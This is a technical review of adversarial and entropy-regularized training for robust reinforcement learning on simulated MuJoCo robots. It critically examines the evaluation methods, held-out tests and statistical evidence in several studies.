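Using a separate validation set and retraining from new seeds removes both effects. For example, one could train Hopper at its standard mass, choose the settings at 0.8 and 1.2 times that mass, and then test only once at 0.7, 1.3 and 1.5 times and report those returns. One should also retrain the chosen configuration from new seeds before testing. A policy that happened to turn out well at 1.2 times the mass will probably also do well at 1.3 times, so new masses alone do not remove the luck. With new seeds, the expected gain in the example above drops to zero. Vinitsky and colleagues later separated validation from test conditions in their own evaluation.

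The other tasks come closer to this standard because nobody used their results to choose the adversary's settings. Those results may even understate what the method can do with settings tuned for each task. The gains on most of these tasks are better evidence than the gain on Hopper, and InvertedPendulum should be counted among these tasks.

### Does the adversary's interference cause the gain?

In the section "Diving Deeper", Tessler and colleagues ask whether the perturbations improve the policy or whether the objective acts as regularization, a built-in preference for simpler or more cautious solutions. During training, the adversary contributes to the actions that generate the data. It also appears in the objective, where the critic estimates returns as if the adversary will keep interfering. The ablation removes the adversary from data collection but keeps it in the objective.

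| Who acts while collecting data | Ordinary objective | Objective with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | DDPG baseline | the ablation |
| Policy and adversary | no such run described | the standard method |

For blending, the training objective alone produced the improvement, and having the adversary act during data collection added only a little stability. The objective alone was not enough to produce the improvement for replacement.

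A likely reason is that a replacing adversary can move further from the policy's own behaviour than a blending one. A blended action lies within 0.2 of the policy's own action, so the policy's data, which include some exploration noise, cover it fairly well. A replacing adversary may choose an action that the policy never takes, and the critic's estimate of that action's value is then extrapolated from data on other actions.

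Tessler and colleagues conclude that replacement needs both the adversary's data and the robust objective. Their ablation supports only the need for the data, because it doesn't test the adversary's data with an ordinary objective. That test matters because the adversary may contribute mostly exploration. In the tuning study, replacement beat the baseline even with no exploration noise, and Tessler and colleagues infer that the adversary supplies enough exploration by itself.

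For blending, a short calculation shows how an objective can regularize. Let $Q(a)$ be the critic's estimate for action $a$ in some state. To first order in $\alpha$, the worst blended action gives

$$\min_b\, Q\big((1-\alpha)a+\alpha b\big) \;\approx\; Q(a) - \alpha\big(\nabla Q\cdot a + \lVert\nabla Q\rVert_1\big)$$

where $\nabla Q$ measures how steeply the estimate changes with each torque, and $\lVert\nabla Q\rVert_1$ adds up the sizes of those slopes. The second penalty term is large wherever a small error in torque would change the outcome a lot, so the policy learns to prefer actions that tolerate errors. With random $b$ centred on zero, the penalty on steepness disappears at this order and the noise itself has an effect only of order $\alpha^2$. This gives a reason to expect that a learned adversary does more than noise, but it holds only for small $\alpha$ and an accurate critic.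 The study does not compare the two.

In the other ablation, Tessler and colleagues reversed the update ratio, so that the adversary learned faster than the policy. For replacement, theory predicts the same result whichever learns faster, but performance fell. They note that the policy received fewer updates in the same number of training steps, which may fully explain the drop. As an alternative, they suggest that a faster adversary drives training towards a poor solution. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) evaluates the policy under its optimal adversary during training and reports improvements against several types of action perturbation, which suggests that a strong adversary is not harmful in itself.

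### Robustness without an adversary

If regularization explains part of the gain, a regularizer with no opponent should produce some of it too. The obvious candidate is entropy regularization, which rewards the policy for keeping its choice of actions spread out:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \tau\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy's action distribution, which is higher when the actions are more random, and the temperature $\tau$ sets the entropy's weight.

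In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) ran this method on the 2019 study's mass tests and compared it with both adversarial methods and DDPG. With a large temperature, it was "at least competitive, if not better". They also prove a robustness guarantee, though for a transformed, more pessimistic reward.

Eysenbach and Levine's comparison is also confounded, because the entropy method used a newer base algorithm, SAC, and wider networks. They therefore gave the two adversarial methods wider networks, a second critic or more exploration noise. These changes generally helped little, but on Hopper the wider network made the method with the replacing adversary the best of all at large masses. Network size alone can therefore change the 2019 method's ranking on Hopper.

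The effect of temperature is clearer in Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*. They trained SAC on modified Pendulum and Hopper tasks at ten fixed temperatures, with a penalty for failure such as falling over and no external noise, using 25 seeds per temperature. At test they deployed each policy's most likely action and added uniform random noise to it. An episode counts as a success if the robot avoids failure. On Hopper, where actions range from −1 to 1, the mean success rates over 100 episodes per policy include these:

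| Temperature in training | No noise | Noise up to ±0.5 | Noise up to ±1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 89% | 83% | 48% |

Runs at the same temperature differed widely (a standard deviation of 38 percentage points at temperature 0.5 and noise up to ±0.5), and the rise was somewhat uneven. The effect was stronger on Pendulum, where success under noise of up to half the maximum torque rose from 16% at temperature 0.1 to 100% at 0.3.

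Massiani and colleagues explain this by the number of safe actions available. When the robot is close to falling, only a few actions keep it upright, so the policy must either stop randomising or risk the penalty for falling. A policy rewarded for randomness therefore learns to stay where many actions are safe, and noise does less damage there.

The added robustness lowers return. Hopper's gait slows as the temperature rises, and some runs at high temperature produce a robot that stands still and collects the reward for staying upright. Such a robot scores very well on the success measure but would score poorly on return, which Tessler and colleagues measured, so the two studies' results are not interchangeable. Massiani and colleagues also did not change the mass or train an adversarial method for comparison. Training with "no noise" still exposes the policy to some disturbance, because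 it chooses its actions at random while it learns, with more variation at higher temperatures.

### Comparison policies for crediting an adversary

The minimum comparison is a run of the same code with $\alpha$ set to zero and the same network, number of policy updates, and number of settings tried on the validation conditions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020), which also sweeps noise probability and mass, includes runs of the blending method with the adversary's weight at zero.

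The next comparison policy is the random-disturbance control, which here is trained with $b$ drawn at random, using the same $\alpha$, in both the data and the objective. When the adversary replaces the agent's actions, a study should also train a policy with an ordinary objective on data that include the adversary's actions, to find out how much of the gain comes from exploration.

The comparison should also include an entropy-regularized policy that uses the same base algorithm, with its temperature tuned as carefully as $\alpha$. If it matches the adversarial policy on unseen masses at equal nominal return, the adversary may still work, but there is little reason to train one. Tessler and colleagues include a baseline without an adversary and an ablation without the adversary's data, but neither separates the effect of a learned adversary from that of random actions.

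## The 2020 adversary-swap test and eight held-out friction settings

Vinitsky and colleagues ran two tests of whether a policy trained against an adversary learns more than how to counter that adversary's pushes. In the first, they ran trained policies against adversaries from other training runs. In the second, they removed the adversary and changed the friction of individual body parts.

They used PPO to train policies on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant with zero, one, three or five adversaries. They trained another policy with domain randomization. The simulator clips the policy's action and the adversary's addition separately because, they explain, clipping the sum would let a policy cancel the adversary by always keeping its own action at the limit.

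### From one adversary to several

The toy example of a point on a line simplifies the paper's own motivating case, a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. Like policy A in the toy example, the robot learns to lean against the one wind it trained with and may fall over when that wind stops.

Making the adversary random doesn't help much, because the usual random policy draws each action from a bell curve around one preferred value. If the curve is narrow, the wind still comes from one side and the robot can counter it, and if the curve is wide, gusts from both sides roughly cancel. Either way, the robot doesn't learn to prepare for a strong, steady wind that could come from either side.

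Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train the policy against a population of adversaries. The program randomly picks one adversary to act throughout each episode. The policy learns from every episode, while each adversary learns only from the episodes it acts in. The adversaries start with different random network weights, and nothing else in the method makes them differ. If the policy learns to brace against a push from one adversary, another can lower its return by pushing from the opposite side.

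Vinitsky and colleagues say they lack a good theory of why this works. The population may approximate the randomised opponent that the game's equilibrium requires, or a larger group may simply be more likely to contain one strong adversary. They suggest, but did not run, an experiment to separate the two explanations, in which a single adversary gets a random input so that it can represent winds from both sides. If the population's advantage then disappeared, that would support the first explanation.

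The study also has no random-disturbance control. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* includes a version of PPO trained with noise, whose gains over plain PPO were limited and varied with the task and the test adversary. But noise that changes at every step is a weak comparison here, for the reason the wind example gives. A fairer control would draw a random push once per episode and keep it constant, or use a population of adversaries that never learn. A policy trained this way would also experience steady wind from both sides. Without such a control, the study cannot separate the benefit of learned adversaries from the benefit of varied, persistent pushes.

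### Reading the swap matrix

Each training run produces a policy and an adversary, or several adversaries. To build a swap matrix, one puts the policies in the rows and the adversaries in the columns and plays every pair. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = J(\pi_i;\,\nu_j,\,\xi_0)$$

which is the return of the policy from run $i$ against the adversary from run $j$, with the simulator's default physics. On the diagonal, $i=j$ and each policy meets the adversary it trained with. These are the returns that a researcher sees at the end of training. Every other cell is a test against a swapped adversary, with the same channel and bound as before.

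The earlier example of a point pushed along a line gives a small matrix of this kind. Policy A trained against a constant push of +1 and its mirror image against −1, while policy B ignores the push. The cells show the distance from zero, so lower is better.

| | Push of +1 | Push of −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 2 |
| Mirror image of A | 2 | 0 |
| Policy B | 1 | 1 |

A and its mirror image are perfect on the diagonal, and their average over both pushes is 1, the same as B's. Neither the diagonal alone nor the row average reveals the problem, so one has to compare the diagonal with the rest of the row.

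Vinitsky and colleagues ran 20 trials for each cell. Policies trained against a single adversary scored high against the adversary they had trained with and very poorly against adversaries from every other seed. All of these adversaries were within the permitted bound, so training should have prepared the policies for them. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that training had settled on a poor solution to the game.

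With three adversaries in training, returns held up across the matrix. This result is harder to interpret because, as Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge, the adversaries in the three-adversary runs may be weaker. Each had less experience to learn from, because every method got the same total of 70 million simulated steps (700 iterations of 100,000). A single adversary learns from all of them, whereas each of three learns from about 23 million. Adversaries with equal access to the robot can also differ in strength. In the 2025 study with the noise-trained policy, one type of action adversary did more damage than the others.

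It would have helped to test the policies from the three-adversary runs against the adversaries from the single-adversary runs, which had all 70 million steps to learn. If those policies still performed well, weak opponents would be a much less likely explanation. This test would have required more episodes but no further training.

Averaging also makes the second matrix look better than it should. In the three-adversary case, each cell shows the policy's mean return against all three adversaries from another run. If a policy earns 3,000 against two of them and 300 against the third, the cell shows 2,100, even though one permitted adversary has almost completely defeated the policy. The lowest of the three returns would have been closer to the worst case.

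A swapped adversary has never trained against the policy it attacks, so a policy that withstands every swapped adversary may still fail against a new one trained to attack it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Policies* that further training protected simulated humanoids against a specific adversary, but not against a new one found by the same method. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* reports that successful new adversaries took longer to find after population training, but that policies trained by self-play, against copies of themselves, held up better against attackers that trained for longer.

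Vinitsky and colleagues respond to the weak-adversary objection with their second test, in which policies trained against populations of adversaries also performed better when the physics changed. How well this answers the objection depends on what the physics tests measured.

### Separate conditions for tuning and testing

Return during training is a poor guide for choosing the learning rate and other settings, because a setting that badly weakens the adversary also raises the return. Vinitsky and colleagues instead borrowed the train-validate-test split from supervised learning. They trained policies with different settings, kept the setting with the best average on a set of validation conditions, retrained with it from ten seeds, and only then ran the policies on a separate test set.

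The validation grid varied torso mass and friction coefficients. On Hopper, both ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times the default. On HalfCheetah and Ant, mass ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and friction from 0.1 to 0.9. The friction multiplier applied to every part of the model at once, including the floor.

This design avoids most of the problems with the 2019 tuning. The published search for Hopper covers six combinations of two learning rates and three values of one other training setting, and Vinitsky and colleagues budgeted an equally large search for every method, including plain PPO. The tuning runs used seed 0 and the final runs used seeds 0 to 9, so nine of the ten final seeds were new. The adversary's bound stayed at 0.25 throughout, which keeps the comparison simple but means the single-adversary results apply to only one strength. A weaker or stronger adversary might have done better.

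The choice of how many adversaries to use is less clearly independent of the test set. Vinitsky and colleagues plot the Hopper test score against the number of adversaries and report that it rises up to three and then roughly declines. They also report that three "and/or" five adversaries beat one on every robot. Reporting both sizes is reasonable, but anyone who picks the better one for each robot has used the test set to choose a setting.

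The test set has eight conditions per robot. Each assigns the highest and lowest friction multipliers from the validation range to different parts of the model, so only the combinations are new. In Hopper's test A, for example, the torso and lower leg get 1.3 times their usual friction, while the floor, upper leg and foot get 0.7 times.

The policies trained against adversaries were not trained with changed friction, but the domain-randomization policy was trained with masses and frictions drawn at random from the validation ranges. Vinitsky and colleagues call it an oracle for this reason and intend it as a strong baseline. Its validation scores therefore measure its performance under its training conditions, and all the friction multipliers in the test set also fall within its training range.

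### Average returns on Hopper

The averages over ten seeds are as follows.

| Training | Validation grid | Eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 1182 | 472 |
| One adversary | 1094 | 913 |
| Three adversaries | 2039 | 1598 |
| Five adversaries | 2021 | 1565 |
| Domain randomization | 2662 | 1636 |

With one adversary, the policy performed 7% worse on the validation grid than with none. In contrast, Pinto and colleagues reported in 2017 that their adversary clearly helped Hopper cope with other masses and friction coefficients. Vinitsky and colleagues tentatively attribute this contradiction to the hand-placed forces in the 2017 work.

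Their conjecture is plausible, since the 2017 adversary could reduce the foot's friction directly and an adversary that adds to the motor commands cannot. But the two studies also used different training algorithms (TRPO in 2017, PPO in 2020), alternated the updates differently, and set different limits on the adversary's strength. The 2020 experiment is therefore not a strict replication, and its result doesn't show that the 2017 result was wrong.

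Vinitsky and colleagues thank Pinto for help reproducing his method, but report no run with forces on the foot. Such a run, with the rest of their code unchanged, would test the conjecture. The library by Chen and colleagues makes such a run easier. It includes the 2017 method with an adversary that pushes Hopper's foot with at most 5 newtons, and it can train the policy with PPO or TRPO.

The contradiction also depends on which column is compared. On the eight tests, training with one adversary nearly doubled the average return, from 472 to 913. The columns probably differ because the validation grid includes mild conditions and the tests do not. A policy that is excellent near the default physics but poor at the edges can therefore do well on the grid and badly on the tests. Policies trained without an adversary seem to fit this pattern, since their average fell by 60% from the grid to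 the tests, while the average for one-adversary policies fell by only 17%. Adversarial training may have lowered returns somewhat near the default and raised them at the edges, which would make the two columns consistent.

The other notable change is that domain randomization's lead over three adversaries fell from 623 points on the grid to 38 on the tests. From these averages, one would probably conclude that a population of three adversaries matches domain randomization on conditions that neither trained on, without anyone having to list which parameters may vary.

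### The same eight tests, one at a time

The appendix gives the result of each test separately, with standard deviations.

| Test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 410 ± 140 | 1170 ± 570 | 2210 ± 630 | 2090 ± 920 | 1610 ± 310 |
| B | 430 ± 150 | 1160 ± 540 | 2240 ± 730 | 2200 ± 880 | 1610 ± 290 |
| C | 560 ± 120 | 490 ± 150 | 610 ± 250 | 580 ± 120 | 1660 ± 260 |
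| D | 420 ± 150 | 1140 ± 560 | 2220 ± 680 | 2130 ± 890 | 1612 ± 360 |
| E | 550 ± 120 | 500 ± 150 | 600 ± 240 | 590 ± 120 | 1680 ± 280 |
| F | 420 ± 150 | 1200 ± 620 | 2080 ± 750 | 2160 ± 890 | 1650 ± 360 |
| G | 420 ± 150 | 1160 ± 590 | 2210 ± 680 | 2160 ± 920 | 1560 ± 340 |
| H | 560 ± 130 | 500 ± 140 | 600 ± 230 | 600 ± 140 | 1710 ± 370 |
| Lowest mean | 410 | 490 | 600 | 580 | 1560 |

Policies trained with three adversaries and those trained with domain randomization have nearly the same average score, but their lowest scores are 600 and 1560, respectively. The domain-randomization policies score about the same in all eight tests. The three-adversary policies outscore them in five tests but score much lower in C, E and H. In those three tests, all the adversarially trained policies score between 490 and 610, and plain PPO scores 550 to 560. Training with one adversary or five made no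 clear difference there.

A score of 600 means the robot usually fell. Hopper earns one point for every step it stays upright, and according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the episode ends early if the torso drops too low or leans too far. A robot that stood still for all 1,000 steps would score about 1,000.

How far one can trust these differences depends on the standard deviations. Vinitsky and colleagues do not say exactly how they combined ten seeds and twenty episodes in them. If the ± shows the spread over ten independently trained policies, the standard error of the difference between two means is

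$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{10}}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two standard deviations. In test C, domain randomization leads three adversaries by 1,050 points with a standard error of about 114, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. In test A, three adversaries lead by 600 with a standard error of 222. That is fairly good evidence, though the spread of 630 points suggests that some seeds produced much worse policies than others. One adversary also clearly beat none in test A, by 760 points with a standard error of 186. In test C it was 70 points behind, with a standard error of 61, which could easily be chance.

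Vinitsky and colleagues report the average over all eight tests without a standard deviation. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they explain that the tests differ so widely in difficulty that a standard deviation across them would not mean much, but the same objection applies to the average.

### Eight tests or two?

Three-adversary policies scored between 2,080 and 2,240 in five of the tests and either 600 or 610 in the other three. Eight really different conditions would be very unlikely to produce scores in two such narrow groups.

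The simulator's friction rule could explain this, though Vinitsky and colleagues do not mention it. According to MuJoCo's documentation, when two parts touch, the simulator uses the larger of their two friction values unless one part has priority. *Mujoco* (2020), a guide to these robots, reprints a Hopper model file in which the foot has a friction of 2.0 and the floor has no value of its own, so MuJoCo's default of 1 applies. In the tests, the foot's friction is therefore either 2.6 or 1.4, while the floor's is at most 1.3. The foot always has the larger value, so the floor's multiplier has no effect. The friction of the robot's upper parts hardly matters either, because the episode ends when the robot falls.

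If this is right, Hopper's eight tests contain only two physical conditions, a foot with more grip than usual and a foot with less. According to the published descriptions, the foot has more grip in C, E and G, but the low scores are in C, E and H. All three results tables in the appendix list H before G, so their labels may have been swapped. The explanation fits every other row.

The eight tests would then hardly be held out, because they would repeat the validation grid's two friction extremes at the default torso mass. The grid multiplies all friction values by 0.7 at one edge and 1.3 at the other, which also gives contact frictions of 1.4 and 2.6. Vinitsky and colleagues had used that grid to choose every method's settings, and domain randomization had trained on the whole range between those extremes.

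It would also explain why the averages came out so close. Five tests have the slippery foot and three the grippy one, and the mean returns in each group are roughly these:

| Foot friction | Tests | Three adversaries | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (low) | 5 | 2,192 | 1,608 |
| 2.6 (high) | 3 | 603 | 1,683 |

With four slippery and four grippy tests, domain randomization would have scored higher, 1,646 to 1,398. With six slippery and two grippy tests, the three-adversary policies would have scored higher, 1,795 to 1,627. The near-tie depends on how many of the eight combinations included a grippy foot, but the minimum stays about the same as long as each condition appears at least once.

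It is less clear why adversarial training helped a great deal when the foot slipped more easily but was useless when it gripped harder. An adversary that adds torques has no direct way to cause either change. This may be why training against it didn't help with the harder grip, but it leaves the benefit on slippery ground unexplained.

The three-adversary policies have a large advantage over the one-adversary policies on Hopper, but it comes from what may be a single physical condition. On the other two robots, the advantage is much smaller. This weakens the evidence that something other than weak opponents explains the three-adversary policies' robustness.

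### Ant and HalfCheetah

The same comparison of average and lowest scores follows for the other robots. The lowest score always comes from test H on Ant and from test A on HalfCheetah.

| Training | Ant: average | Ant: lowest | HalfCheetah: average | HalfCheetah: lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 2908 | 130 | 5592 | 4400 |
| One adversary | 3206 | 420 | 5664 | 5110 |
| Three adversaries | 3272 | 210 | 6046 | 4960 |
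| Five adversaries | 3203 | 160 | 6406 | 5560 |
| Domain randomization | 3613 | 700 | 3656 | 2800 |

On Ant, training with three adversaries gives a higher average score than training with one, but its lowest score is 210, compared with 420 for one. Training with five gives about the same average as training with one, and its lowest score is 160. Whether a population of adversaries is better than a single one therefore depends on whether the methods are judged by their average or their worst case.

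The evidence for this reversal is much weaker than on Hopper. In test H, the scores are 420 ± 300 for one adversary and 210 ± 220 for three. The difference of 210 has a standard error of about 118, so ten more seeds could well eliminate or reverse it. The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to be too low, but this matters less here because all five methods scored lowest on the same test.

Ant's average, like Hopper's, combines two very different groups of tests. In four tests every method scored above 5,200, and in the other four none exceeded 1,400. In the easy group, policies trained against three adversaries beat those trained against one by about 215 points, a real difference given the small standard deviations (100 against 200 in test B, for instance). In the hard group, policies trained against one adversary were ahead by about 78 points, well within the noise. The population's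 higher average on Ant therefore comes entirely from conditions in which the robot could already walk.

On HalfCheetah, one adversary raised the average score by only 1.3%. It raised the lowest score from 4,400 to 5,110, but this may be chance, because the standard deviation of the policies without an adversary in that test is 2,160. The difference in lowest score between one adversary (5,110) and three (4,960) is certainly too small to interpret. With five adversaries, both the average and the lowest score were the highest, which is probably the strongest evidence outside Hopper for using a population of adversaries.

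Domain randomization did badly on HalfCheetah in both the tests and validation. It scored 3,864 on the validation grid, against 5,659 for plain PPO, even though it had trained on exactly those ranges. Vinitsky and colleagues note that it did better at low friction and much worse elsewhere. They suspect that maximising an average means accepting lower return in some conditions to gain more in others.

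That cannot be the whole explanation, because a policy that sacrificed some conditions to maximise the average would still have the higher average, and plain PPO beat this policy by 1,795 points on nearly the same average that this policy was trained to maximise. Training must have failed to find a good policy, and Vinitsky and colleagues also partly blame optimisation difficulties. When they moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method on HalfCheetah. The first range contains only friction values below the default, so this policy was never trained on the standard robot. Learning to run may have been too hard in that range.

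They count this sensitivity against domain randomization, since adversarial training needed no friction range. That is fair, but someone must also choose the adversary's bound, and they tried only one value. Chen and colleagues trained their walking robots with a different algorithm, SAC, and used much narrower ranges, within 10% of the default values of gravity, body shape and motor strength. In their single-source tests, domain randomization performed best among the online methods under changed dynamics.

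## Training a new adversary against a finished policy

An evaluator can train a new adversary against the finished policy, as Pinto and colleagues did in 2017, instead of taking one from another training run, as in the 2020 swap test.

### The procedure

Freezing the policy turns a two-player game into an ordinary training problem. As Gleave and colleagues set it out, the next state normally depends on the actions of both players. Once the policy $\pi$ stops changing, its action is just one more thing that the simulator works out from the current state $s$. The adversary, choosing action $b$, then faces the transition rule

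$$T_{\text{adv}}(s,b) = T(s,a,b), \qquad a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)$$

where $T$ is the original rule. The policy has become part of the environment, like gravity. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can now train the adversary, with the same zero-sum reward as before.

The evaluator has to fix the channel and the bound before this training starts. Studies often reuse the values from the policy's own training. *UACER* (2025), for example, tuned the adversary's force for each task so that it was strong enough to produce robustness, and capped it so that the policy did not collapse. That approach makes sense for training, but a test bound should preferably come from the forces the robot may meet, because a limit that keeps training stable may be far too gentle or far too harsh for testing.

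The evaluator then trains several adversaries from different seeds, ideally with more than one algorithm, and saves each at intervals because the last version may not be the strongest. In one game in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, the attackers' average return against ordinary victims fell after about 20 million steps. The evaluator picks the most damaging adversary, runs it again on fresh episodes to avoid relying on a lucky estimate, and reports the return with the number of steps, seeds and settings tried.

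### Why a failed attack proves little

Suppose the evaluator trains $K$ adversaries, all within the permitted class $\mathcal{N}$. Then

$$\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}} J(\pi;\nu,\xi_0) \;\le\; \min_{k\le K} J(\pi;\nu_k,\xi_0)$$

because each of the $K$ adversaries is a member of the class. The left side is the true worst case, and the right side is what a study can report. Adding an adversary to the pool can lower the reported number but never raise it, apart from sampling noise. A successful attack therefore settles the matter, since it exhibits a permitted disturbance under which the policy fails, whereas a failed one leaves the question open.

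A little arithmetic shows how weak a few failures are. If each training run has a 10% chance of finding a devastating adversary, five runs all miss it with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%, and ten runs with probability 35%. It takes 29 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, prove a result of this form for adversaries drawn at random. If one draw lands close enough to the worst adversary with probability $p$, then

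$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-p)}$$

draws suffice to miss it with probability at most $\delta$. They concede that the quantities behind $p$ are hard to estimate. There is a worse problem for an evaluator: if the chosen algorithm cannot find the damaging attack at all, $p$ is zero and no number of seeds will help. A second algorithm may then be worth more than many extra seeds of the first.

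### Simulated robot contests

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies that other researchers had trained and released. These policies, which they call victims, control simulated robots in two-player contests: a penalty shoot-out, sumo wrestling between humanoids or between four-legged "ants", and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. Each victim had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million steps against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent.

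Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, 1.5 to 3% of its victim's training. It could sample the victim's actions but had no access to the victim's network weights, and it earned a reward only for winning. In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of episodes as the blocker, compared with 47% for the normal opponent. It never stood up, but dropped to the floor in a contorted position, and the victim, playing the runner, fell over without any contact.

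An opponent that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of episodes in this game, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. Gleave and colleagues investigated how the adversary won by replacing the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a constant. This "masked" runner lost 78% of episodes against the normal opponent, more than before, but won 99% against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed. The runner could still have won against this adversary, so its defeat was a fault of its policy.

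The attack did less well in the other games. In humanoid sumo, where a player who falls loses immediately, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but against the other two victims the adversaries won 62% and 45% of episodes, less often than the normal opponents did. The attack performed poorly in ant sumo. Gleave and colleagues suggest that ants are harder to attack because the adversary controls fewer of the numbers that the victim observes. That may well be right, but the ants could also have weaknesses that this algorithm did not find in 20 million steps.

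The natural remedy is to train the victim further against the adversary that beat it. Gleave and colleagues tried this on the runner in two ways. Retraining against the adversary alone cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the runner lost its ability to play against the normal opponent. When each episode used either the adversary or the normal opponent, chosen at random, the runner became equally resistant to the adversary, and the normal opponent's win rate rose only from 48% to 57%.

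Gleave and colleagues then froze the retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. A researcher who had stopped after the first retest would have reported that retraining almost eliminated the vulnerability. Retraining did have some value, though, because it apparently forced the attack to become more physical. The new adversaries lay on the ground and tripped the runner, whereas the first had not needed to touch it. Gleave and colleagues take this as a reason to scale up the defence.

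The 3% figure covers a single run, but the results use the best of five seeds for each victim. Together, the five runs take 100 million steps, or 7 to 15% of the victim's training. The researchers also tuned the attack's settings by hand and with a random search of 100 samples. The extra runs and tuning hardly weaken the result, since a defender gains nothing from the attacker's failed runs, but they matter when someone compares attack budgets between studies.

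### Counting the attacker's steps

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, a 2022 study by Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave, measures robustness by the number of training steps a new adversary needs before it outperforms the victim, because a win rate after 20 million steps doesn't show how hard the adversary was to find. The study used five victims per training method, each trained for 25 million steps, and three adversaries per victim, each trained for up to 50 million.

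In Laser Tag, a grid game in which two players score by hitting each other with a light beam, attackers needed on average fewer than 15 million training steps to outperform victims trained by self-play. They needed almost twice as many against victims trained with a population of 80 opponents. Each opponent trained for as long as the victim, so this defence took 81 × 25 million steps, or about 2 billion, while adding perhaps 15 million to the attacker's training. Czempin and Gleave argue that this much extra training is often tolerable, because a policy's owner may be able to restrict how often an attacker can query it.

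In Czempin and Gleave's other game, Simple Push, training against two opponents protected the victim as well as training against sixteen. Attackers then had to train for at least as many steps as the victim had. Czempin and Gleave attribute the difference between the games to the small number of sensible strategies in Simple Push.

The number of training steps an attacker needs to succeed depends on the threshold for success. In Laser Tag, attackers took fewer steps to first beat the self-play policy than the population-trained one, but the self-play policy did better against attackers trained for longer. A plot of the victim's return against the attacker's training steps shows both results. It should include individual attackers as well as their average, because a single early success is enough to defeat the policy.

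### From opponents to forces

The contest win rates don't measure how easily a new force adversary could topple Hopper, because an opponent differs from a disturbance force in two ways. The runner observes its opponent, and the masking test shows that the first attack worked through those observations. Hopper's policy reads only its own body's positions and velocities, so a push can affect it only through the motion the push causes. An opponent's strength is also limited by its simulated body, while the evaluator sets a force adversary's limit directly.

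The procedure, its one-sided bound and the warning all carry over unchanged: a policy can withstand both random disturbances and the adversary it trained against, yet still fail against a new adversary.

The number of training steps an adversary needs to make a policy fail is a less useful measure of robustness to wind than of robustness to a malicious attacker, because only the attacker has a training budget. A fatal sequence of gusts that takes an algorithm a long time to find may also be rare in nature, but the two are only loosely related. A learned adversary can quickly find a precisely timed series of pushes that the weather would almost never produce.

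### The 2023 herding study

Dong and colleagues applied the procedure to forces. Their method keeps a "herd" of ten adversaries and, in each round, trains the policy against only the three that currently lower its return most. This is a compromise between optimizing for the worst case and optimizing for the average. Training against only the worst adversary can make the policy too cautious if the permitted forces include implausible ones, while averaging over all ten, as in the population method of 2020, can give the worst adversary too little weight.

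The adversaries push on chosen points of the body, following the 2017 design. Dong and colleagues froze each policy and tested it with no disturbance, with random noise on its actions, and against an adversary newly trained to lower its return. They repeated the adversary training with ten seeds. The table gives the normalised returns of the policies trained with TRPO.

| Robot and test | No adversary | One adversary | Population | Herd |
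|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, no disturbance | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Hopper, action noise | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Hopper, new adversary | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.70 ± 0.01 | 0.84 ± 0.14 |
| HalfCheetah, no disturbance | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah, action noise | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| HalfCheetah, new adversary | 0.16 ± 0.10 | 0.19 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.36 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
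| Walker2d, no disturbance | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Walker2d, action noise | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Walker2d, new adversary | 0.36 ± 0.26 | 0.34 ± 0.12 | 0.34 ± 0.22 | 0.68 ± 0.23 |

Action noise is a poor substitute for the new adversary. On HalfCheetah, the one-adversary and herd policies both score 0.76 under noise, but under the new adversary the one-adversary policy scores 0.19 and the herd policy scores 0.52. On Walker2d, the policies trained without an adversary lose less than a tenth of their return under noise and more than half under the new adversary.

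In the 2023 test, training against a single force adversary gave no clear protection against a new one on HalfCheetah or Walker2d, even though both adversaries pushed on the same points. In the corresponding 2017 test, the adversarially trained policies performed better than the others. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the 2023 networks were much larger (three layers of 256 units) and the searches for adversaries may have differed in length. But the 2023 result makes the 2017 one look less general.

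The herd's lead is more convincing. If the ± values are standard deviations over ten seeds, the herd beats the next-best method under attack by about two to three standard errors on each robot. The size of a policy's drop in score can be misleading. The population policy's score on Walker2d drops by only 0.09 under the new adversary, the least of any policy, because it was just 0.43 to begin with.

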